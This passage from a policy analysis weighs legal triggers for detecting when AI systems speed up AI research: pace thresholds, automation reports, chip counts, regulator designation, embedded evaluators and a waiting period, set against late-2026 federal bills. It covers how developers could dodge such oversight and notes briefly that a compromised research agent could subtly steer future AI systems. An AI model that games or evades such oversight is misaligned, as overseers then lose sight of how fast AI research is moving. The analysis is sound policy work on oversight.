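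### A doubling of pace

A numerical trigger would avoid many of these arguments about wording. A law could require a report when a developer's models improve at twice the normal pace for a year and AI research is a likely cause. Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed attempt at such a test, and a law that used one would face the same difficulties.

The first problem is to decide what is normal. Anthropic explains a doubling with an example in "effective" scale, which combines growth in training compute with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9 times. Two years of that progress would be 9 × 9, or 81 times, so a company that achieved 81 times in one year would have doubled its pace. More generally,

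pace = log(growth in the year) / log(growth in a normal year)

Whether a developer has to report depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy used average progress from early 2018 to early 2024, which the company put at about 35-fold a year. If a developer's effective scale grows 200-fold in a year, its pace is about 2.4 times normal against a 9-fold baseline, so it has to report, but only about 1.5 times normal against a 35-fold baseline, so it doesn't.

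Anthropic now compares progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models. This makes a false alarm less likely, but companies will find it harder to observe a rate without AI as they rely on AI for more of their work. Google DeepMind's version uses "historical rates", which could include recent years when AI had already sped up the work.

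A baseline that moves with recent progress can also miss a gradual acceleration. If research speeds up by 30 percent each year, its pace more than doubles in three years but is never double that of the previous year.

Developer B would have no baseline, because it has trained only one model. A law could use the industry average instead, but then a new company might seem to accelerate only because it had copied published methods.

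### Deciding what caused the gain

Even with a good baseline, someone has to separate AI's effect from that of everything else. The table uses Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which compute and efficiency each triple.

| Case | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Combined growth | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 1 |
| AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
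| AI triples the pace of efficiency gains | 3 times | 27 times | 81 times | 2 |
| The company buys far more chips | 27 times | 3 times | 81 times | 2 |

For overall progress to double while compute grows as usual, AI must triple the pace of efficiency gains. A company where AI had only doubled the pace of algorithmic research would fall short. Another company could double its overall progress just by buying chips, without any help from AI. Anthropic would exclude that case because it asks whether the gain is plausibly due in large part to automated research rather than to extra staff or compute.

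In practice, research acceleration will have several causes. If a company doubles its chips, hires 300 people and starts using better agents in the same year, it can plausibly credit any of them for its faster progress. The company knows the most about the causes and also has the strongest interest in the answer. Google DeepMind intends to use information about its own progress for this assessment, which makes sense for a company, but a regulator would need records it does not have.

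"Plausible" is a sensible standard if the threshold only triggers a report, because an unnecessary report is a small burden. If it triggered an audit or a limit on research, companies would want a stricter standard of proof, and confirming that the threshold had been met would take longer.

Triggers that require sustained acceleration give late warnings. If a developer has to report only after a year at twice the normal pace, it will have made two years' worth of progress by then. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires five times the 2024 pace for several months. If that means three months, the company will have made as much progress as 15 months would have brought at the 2024 pace before it confirms the acceleration. A shorter period would give an earlier warning, but a company that finishes only two or three models a year would have too few results to tell a trend from one unusually good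 model.

Anthropic partly avoids the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A legal duty based on expectation would be harder to enforce, because two honest forecasters could disagree, and a company that wanted to wait could choose the forecast that predicts a later doubling.

A numerical trigger would also give companies a reason not to measure acceleration. Anthropic voluntarily publishes the share of its research that Claude leads. If a figure above some level led to fines or audits, a company might stop collecting it, survey fewer people or classify more of its agents' work as human work. A law with such a trigger would therefore need to require developers to keep the underlying records, and penalize failing to keep them at least as heavily as failing to report.

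### The objection that the tests are too vague

Companies could challenge a duty based on material acceleration as unconstitutionally vague. Courts in the United States can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it however they like. A company that might owe $2 million a day has a fair interest in knowing whether a 20 percent increase in pace is material. With no settled way to measure acceleration, two companies with the same increase could reasonably reach different answers.

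The usual reply is that American law already uses many standards that depend on judgment. Public companies must disclose material facts to investors, and the Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court declined to replace that judgment with a simple rule for merger talks. Courts also generally accept less precision in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws.

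The federal rule on cybersecurity incidents is a particularly close precedent. A public company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Adding the second requirement to H.R. 9477 would be useful because it would stop a developer from delaying the start of the seven-day period by putting off the decision.

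This reply probably refutes the claim that no court could apply such a standard, but it is less convincing as evidence that companies would know how to apply it. Securities lawyers can draw on decades of decisions, and share prices often show whether investors cared about a piece of news. Companies judging research acceleration would have neither past decisions nor a market price to guide them. The reports under H.R. 9477 would also be confidential, so companies could not learn from each other's reports.

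Official examples could help clarify what counts as material, as court decisions do in securities law. S. 4656 requires them, and the Commerce Secretary could include them in guidelines under H.R. 9477. A coding assistant with no measurable effect on a research programme might be an example of something that is not material, while agents that halve the time to the next model might be an example of something that is. Many cases in between would remain uncertain, but a company could at least see whether its own was more likely to be material or not.

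### Setting thresholds in advance

The Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, has proposed choosing the thresholds before they are needed. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to employees of AI companies who called on governments to "pace" frontier AI. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but if it becomes necessary, they want governments first to specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

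Such a threshold would depend on risk as well as speed. A company might research harmless improvements twice as fast without reaching it, while a smaller speedup could be enough if it brought forward a dangerous ability. This fits the purpose of the law better than a threshold based only on a doubling of research speed. But regulators would have to estimate the danger as well as the pace, and they don't yet have a reliable measure of either.

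Agreeing on a threshold early makes it easier to be impartial, because no one yet knows which company will reach it first. Once a company is close, it will have billions of dollars at stake and good reasons to dispute the method. But a number chosen early may be a poor one. Anthropic has changed its own threshold repeatedly in less than two years, and a statute would be harder to correct.

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their research and how quickly AI is improving, which would help governments choose a sensible threshold. They do not want the law to require this, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management, including incident reports, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how models should behave. They also cite H.R. 9477 as a bill that would cover models a company uses only internally.

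The voluntary part of the plan is its weakest. Companies may share figures freely when nothing depends on them, but be more reluctant when the figures could show that a company has passed a threshold. One of the proposal's five criteria is that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. A threshold based on voluntary measurements could disadvantage them, because the company that measured its research most carefully would be the easiest to catch.

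## Triggers that do without a measure of acceleration

A nuclear power plant has government inspectors on site even if nobody has shown that something is wrong with the reactor. An AI law could similarly bind a developer because of a fact that is easy to prove, such as the number of chips it uses, and then rely on reports, officials or inspectors to discover whether its research has sped up.

The four main designs are regular reports on automation, a test based on computing power, designation by a regulator, and evaluators who work inside the company. They all also need a coverage trigger, because someone has to decide which companies file reports or admit evaluators. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest duties to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some meaningful level of it, but they don't propose a level.

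Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would use a company's value as the trigger. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Developer B has already spent $3 billion of its investors' money, so it would almost certainly need Congress's approval even though it has no revenue. But the framework doesn't define an "AI company", and nobody can be sure what a private company is worth until it next sells shares.

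### Regular reports on automation

Under this design, a covered developer answers the same questions about its research every month or quarter, whether or not anything has changed. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring developers to send these standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports could include much the same figures that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose, such as the share of research spending that goes to AI agents. They could also cover how the company decides to expand its internal use of a research agent and what has gone wrong with the agents it already uses.

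A standard form would require companies to report these figures even if they saw no danger in faster research, which California's quarterly summaries do not. Most of the evidence should already exist in budgets, code repositories and the software that assigns jobs to chips. Two of the paper's co-authors, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, work at companies that would have to file such reports.

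Reports that begin before research speeds up would also give regulators the baseline that a direct test of acceleration lacks. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that perform well across a range of possible futures. Reporting seems to be one, because if AI never speeds up research much, the reports will only have added some paperwork.

The main weakness is the delay in quarterly reporting. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about 18 months. Suppose that the company has 30 days after each quarter to file. If a tenfold increase began on the first day of a quarter, the regulator would learn of it four months later, after more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace. If the pace only doubled, eight months' worth of progress would occur in that time, which is far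 less serious.

Monthly reports would help, and a law could also require an extra report whenever a company first uses a new model in its research. The company knows that date, and if faster research brings new models sooner, the reports will come sooner too.

Whether companies report honestly is a separate problem. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball compares current AI laws to a rule that makes Walmart publish its accounts without having them audited. Jayapal's framework would require executives to sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. That should deter them from inventing figures, but a company could still count AI's work in ways that favour it.

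The reports also need a competent reader. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to track how AI systems research and develop later models. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. CAISI could track this research much better with standard reports than with whatever companies choose to publish.

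### Computing power

A law could count the chips a company has available instead of the operations that went into one model. This would cover inference as well as training. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single frontier developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The number of chips therefore limits the size of the automated workforce a company can run.

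President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, is a precedent. It told companies to report any cluster of chips in one data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At the chip speed used in earlier sections, that is about 100,000 chips. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

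Developer B's training run took 3 × 10^26 operations, so B would have needed a cluster of this size to finish it in 116 days. If B took longer, it could have used fewer chips and stayed below the line. The estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much research compute on experiments as on final training runs gives a rough guide to Developer C. If C followed the same pattern and trained its best model within a year, its research would have used 6 × 10^26 operations in all, or about 63,000 chips running for a year. That would put C below the old federal line but above a line at 50,000, and serving customers would add to its total.

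This test holds up better than a training threshold when algorithms improve. C could train its next model with a tenth of the compute, but it would probably keep its chips and use them for more experiments. Hiding the hardware would also be hard, because a hundred thousand chips need well over 100 megawatts of power, and the companies that sell the chips and the electricity keep records. The order counted each data centre separately, so a company could stay below the threshold by spreading its chips across several sites, but a company-wide total would prevent that.

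The biggest drawback is that many companies with large numbers of chips don't do frontier research. Cloud companies rent most of theirs to customers, and a carmaker may use tens of thousands for self-driving software. Lawmakers could count chips towards whichever company decides what runs on them, which would exclude most of a cloud company's chips but not the carmaker's. A short questionnaire would be a tolerable burden for the carmaker, but a resident inspector would be too much.

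Cloud companies could help check the figures. Ansari describes proposals for providers of computing power to identify their customers, as banks do, and keep records for regulators. But a developer with its own data centres would supply the evidence about itself. Ansari found that 15 of 20 ways to govern inference rely on technology already in commercial use, but that this readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the models.

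A company's total computing power also stays the same when it moves chips from customers to research agents. A law could therefore add an event trigger, such as an inquiry when a company gives more than a set number of chips to AI-run research. An absolute number would be a better trigger than a share of the company's computing power, because a share would treat companies differently even when they run research agents on the same number of chips. For example, a company that gives agents 5 percent of its million chips and one that gives them half of its 100,000 chips both run agents on 50,000 chips. If the threshold were a fifth of computing power, only the smaller company would face an inquiry.

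Companies could still relabel the work. When an agent attempts research tasks and the company trains on the results, the same chips are arguably doing research and training at once. A trigger could instead count all computing that doesn't serve paying customers, since sales leave invoices that an auditor can check. That count would include ordinary experiments, so crossing the threshold would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove that AI runs the research. The count also wouldn't rise if a better model made the same number of chips twice as productive.

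### Designation by a regulator

The legislature could instead let a regulator name the developers that need closer attention. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Secretary this role, but not the power to question Developer B to find out whether the law should cover it.

A more useful version would let the regulator send questions to any company with substantial computing power, and to the chip sellers and cloud companies that supply it, but require stronger evidence before designating a company for heavier duties. This would suit the case of Developer C, whose research model falls below the American compute threshold. The rule would also be harder to game, because companies couldn't avoid it by keeping a model just under a published number.

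Designation can be slow. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate financial companies for stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014 after more than a year of review, and a federal court struck down the designation in March 2016, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. A developer whose research ran at four times the normal pace would make five years' worth of progress in the 15 months between the designation and the ruling. A law could reduce the damage by imposing light duties, such as keeping records and answering questions, while the regulator and the courts decide.

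The regulator also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposal for approving frontier models, warns that an approval requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. Designation has the same problem at an earlier stage, because officials have to read a company's questionnaire and understand its research before they can decide whether the law should cover it.

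Ball doubts that officials could design good safety standards now, and thinks trying would probably make companies' practices worse. His objection is less persuasive against asking companies questions, which doesn't tell them how to do their research. It has more force if officials must use the answers to decide which companies' research is dangerous, since that takes much of the same technical judgment.

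Another risk is favouritism. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use poorly designed powers to slow research at every company except one it preferred. Designation seems especially open to this because officials choose companies one at a time. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, though appeals take time. It would be safer to cover the largest developers automatically and use designation only to add others, so that an official could not exempt a favourite among the largest.

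### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work at a company without reporting to its managers. They can see which models staff use, how many agents are running and what the experiments are producing. If research speeds up in April, they may notice it that same month instead of waiting months for a quarterly report.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test systems before internal use, or place them within certain companies to audit or supervise research. They cite American nuclear and bank supervision as models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" in an outline for legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff wants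 the law to require truly independent monitors at all the companies.

Some outside scrutiny is coming without a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that leading AI companies agreed to use external auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, and that the White House later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Schiff replied that moral authority is not enough in an industry with so much profit at stake (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A company such as Developer B, which has no customers to reassure, has little reason to join.

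An evaluator who stays with a developer can follow changes that happen between annual audits. Illinois will require annual compliance audits of large developers from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Ball expects that, even on a cautious view, automated research might bring noticeably better models every one to two months. At that rate, six to twelve of them could appear between one audit and the next.

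Evaluators could also examine risks that don't depend on the pace of research. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one might subtly influence future AI systems. Evaluators with employee-like access would be insiders too, so a company could reasonably insist that they work on its premises, pass security checks and take no files home. But if it also decided which meetings they attended and which logs they read, they would see only what it chose to show them. The law would have to guarantee them access to the records that show how the company uses its chips and models.

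The biggest dispute is over who should employ the evaluators. Ball favours private auditors with public oversight, as in company accounting. He puts the average cost of a public company's audit at less than 0.1 percent of revenue. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, also wants a competitive market of verifiers. In comments published by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and moves too fast for fixed rules.

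When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. Congress then restricted auditors' advisory work for the companies they audit and created a board to supervise auditors. An AI evaluator chosen and paid by the company it evaluates would face a similar temptation to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

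AI evaluators also lack the detailed accounting principles that financial auditors apply. Ball mainly wants auditors to check that companies follow their own safety plans. If a plan doesn't cover the pace of research, the company could pass that audit while its research tripled in speed. The law would have to tell evaluators to look for acceleration and report it. Evaluators would be as uncertain about what counts as material as companies are under a direct acceleration clause, but they would have less at stake. An evaluator could report a suspicion and keep investigating, whereas a company deciding whether to report itself might face a fine of $2 million a day.

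Evaluators may also come to see things the company's way after years of working beside its staff. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. Good AI evaluators can easily find better-paid work at the companies they evaluate. A much shorter limit and a ban of a year or two on taking such jobs would therefore make sense, though both rules would make evaluators harder to recruit.

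### The federal bills of late 2026

By December 2026, three federal proposals combined some of these designs: the revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and when.

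| Proposal | Who evaluates | Main event trigger | Effect on a developer that releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Recurring assessments, incidents and release | Binds it, but lightly unless it also has revenue, if the July tests remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Release, which needs prior approval | Doesn't require it to seek approval |
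| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Internal or external deployment | Requires testing before internal use, if the final definitions cover the developer |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. It is weak in Developer B's case because the revenue condition in the July text exempts B from the independent audit. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July text would also let the government suspend development of a dangerous model. To use that power against B, officials would first need to know what B was developing.

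The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model. This is much stricter than requiring a transparency report, but the trigger is the same. Developer A could still use a new model for research without a license until it was ready to sell the model, and Developer B would never have to apply for one.

The SAFE draft comes closest to addressing the problem. One of its sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, embedded government evaluators would also test models before internal deployment, so even a developer with no customers would need to pass a test before its staff used a model.

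The draft would also let CAISI limit the growth of companies' model capabilities, or the inputs to their development, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would bring back the arguments about how to measure that growth. A limit on inputs would be easier to apply, because evaluators can count the chips that run research agents, but it would need regular revision, since each new model may do more research with the same chips.

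Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If full automation happened on the day the act passed, Chan and colleagues' tenfold increase in pace could be complete before the evaluators started work. The sponsors could shorten the wait by requiring companies to register and keep records immediately, which doesn't depend on new testing standards.

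None of the three is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

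### A waiting period between models

Amodei's outline includes another trigger that needs no measure of pace. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. The duty would begin when the company finished the model or first wanted to use it for research, both of which leave records.

The delay would matter more as research sped up. Suppose a developer normally takes 180 days to build each model, using the previous one to help, and automation cuts this to 45 days. If the developer must wait 90 days before using each new model this way, the cycle takes 270 days without automation and 135 with it. Automation then makes the developer twice as fast instead of four times as fast. The real effect of the wait would be smaller, because the developer could keep working with its older model in the meantime.

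A waiting period would also give evaluators time to test each model before it changed the research. Its weak point is the definition of a new model, because a company that improved one model every day could argue that it never had a new one. The law would therefore need to count gradual changes, perhaps by requiring another wait after a certain amount of further training. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, however slowly companies build it.

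### How the designs compare

The ratings in the table are judgments, and they assume that regulators have the staff and access each design needs.

| Design | Timeliness | Outside verification | Resistance to gaming | Burden on firms that pose no such risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Moderate: late by up to one interval and the filing time | Low without an audit | Low to moderate: companies classify their own work | Low if the form is short |
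| Computing power | Early for coverage, poor for detecting acceleration | High for total chips, moderate for their use | Moderate to high: chips are hard to hide but easy to relabel | Moderate: covers some carmakers and other heavy users |
| Designation | Low to moderate: review and appeals take time | Moderate to high with broad power to demand records | High: no published line to stay under | Low if officials choose well |
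| Embedded evaluators | High: they can notice a change within weeks | High with guaranteed access to records | Moderate to high: companies may limit what they see | High for each company, so coverage must be narrow |
| Direct acceleration test | Low: needs months of results | Low: depends on a disputed baseline | Low: rewards companies that don't measure | Low |

Embedded evaluators are the strongest of these designs for finding acceleration, but the law needs another way to identify the companies where they should work. A test based on computing power does that well. The two would work best together with no revenue condition and a company-wide threshold of about 50,000 chips. Companies above the threshold would answer a short questionnaire, and only those doing frontier research on general-purpose models would have to admit evaluators. Others, such as the carmaker, would have no further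 obligations.

Developer A is far above the threshold, so evaluators would already be on site when its newest model started work. If A's research tripled in speed between April and September, they could report the acceleration in the spring or early summer without waiting for a release, an incident or the end of a quarter. A handful of evaluators couldn't follow all the teams at a developer as large as A, so they would have to start with the records of how A uses its chips and then visit the teams whose use of agents had changed most.

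Scrutiny would increase most for Developer B. Training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would take 50,000 chips about 230 days, so B is probably above the line unless it trained very slowly. If B didn't return the questionnaire, its chip suppliers or cloud provider could still identify it. Ten evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about half a percent of B's average yearly spending. They would be the first outsiders to see B's only model in use, and could tell the government about a research acceleration that no current law requires B to disclose.

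Developer C is a closer case. If it uses about 63,000 chips for research, the test covers it even though its best model is below the American training threshold. Evaluators would then examine the model that does the research instead of the older one on sale. But the 63,000 figure is an estimate based on another company's spending in 2024. If C ran fewer experiments and used only 40,000 chips in total, the test would no longer cover it. The regulator would then need the power to designate C to cover it, and C's public products would at least give officials a reason to ask what else it was using.
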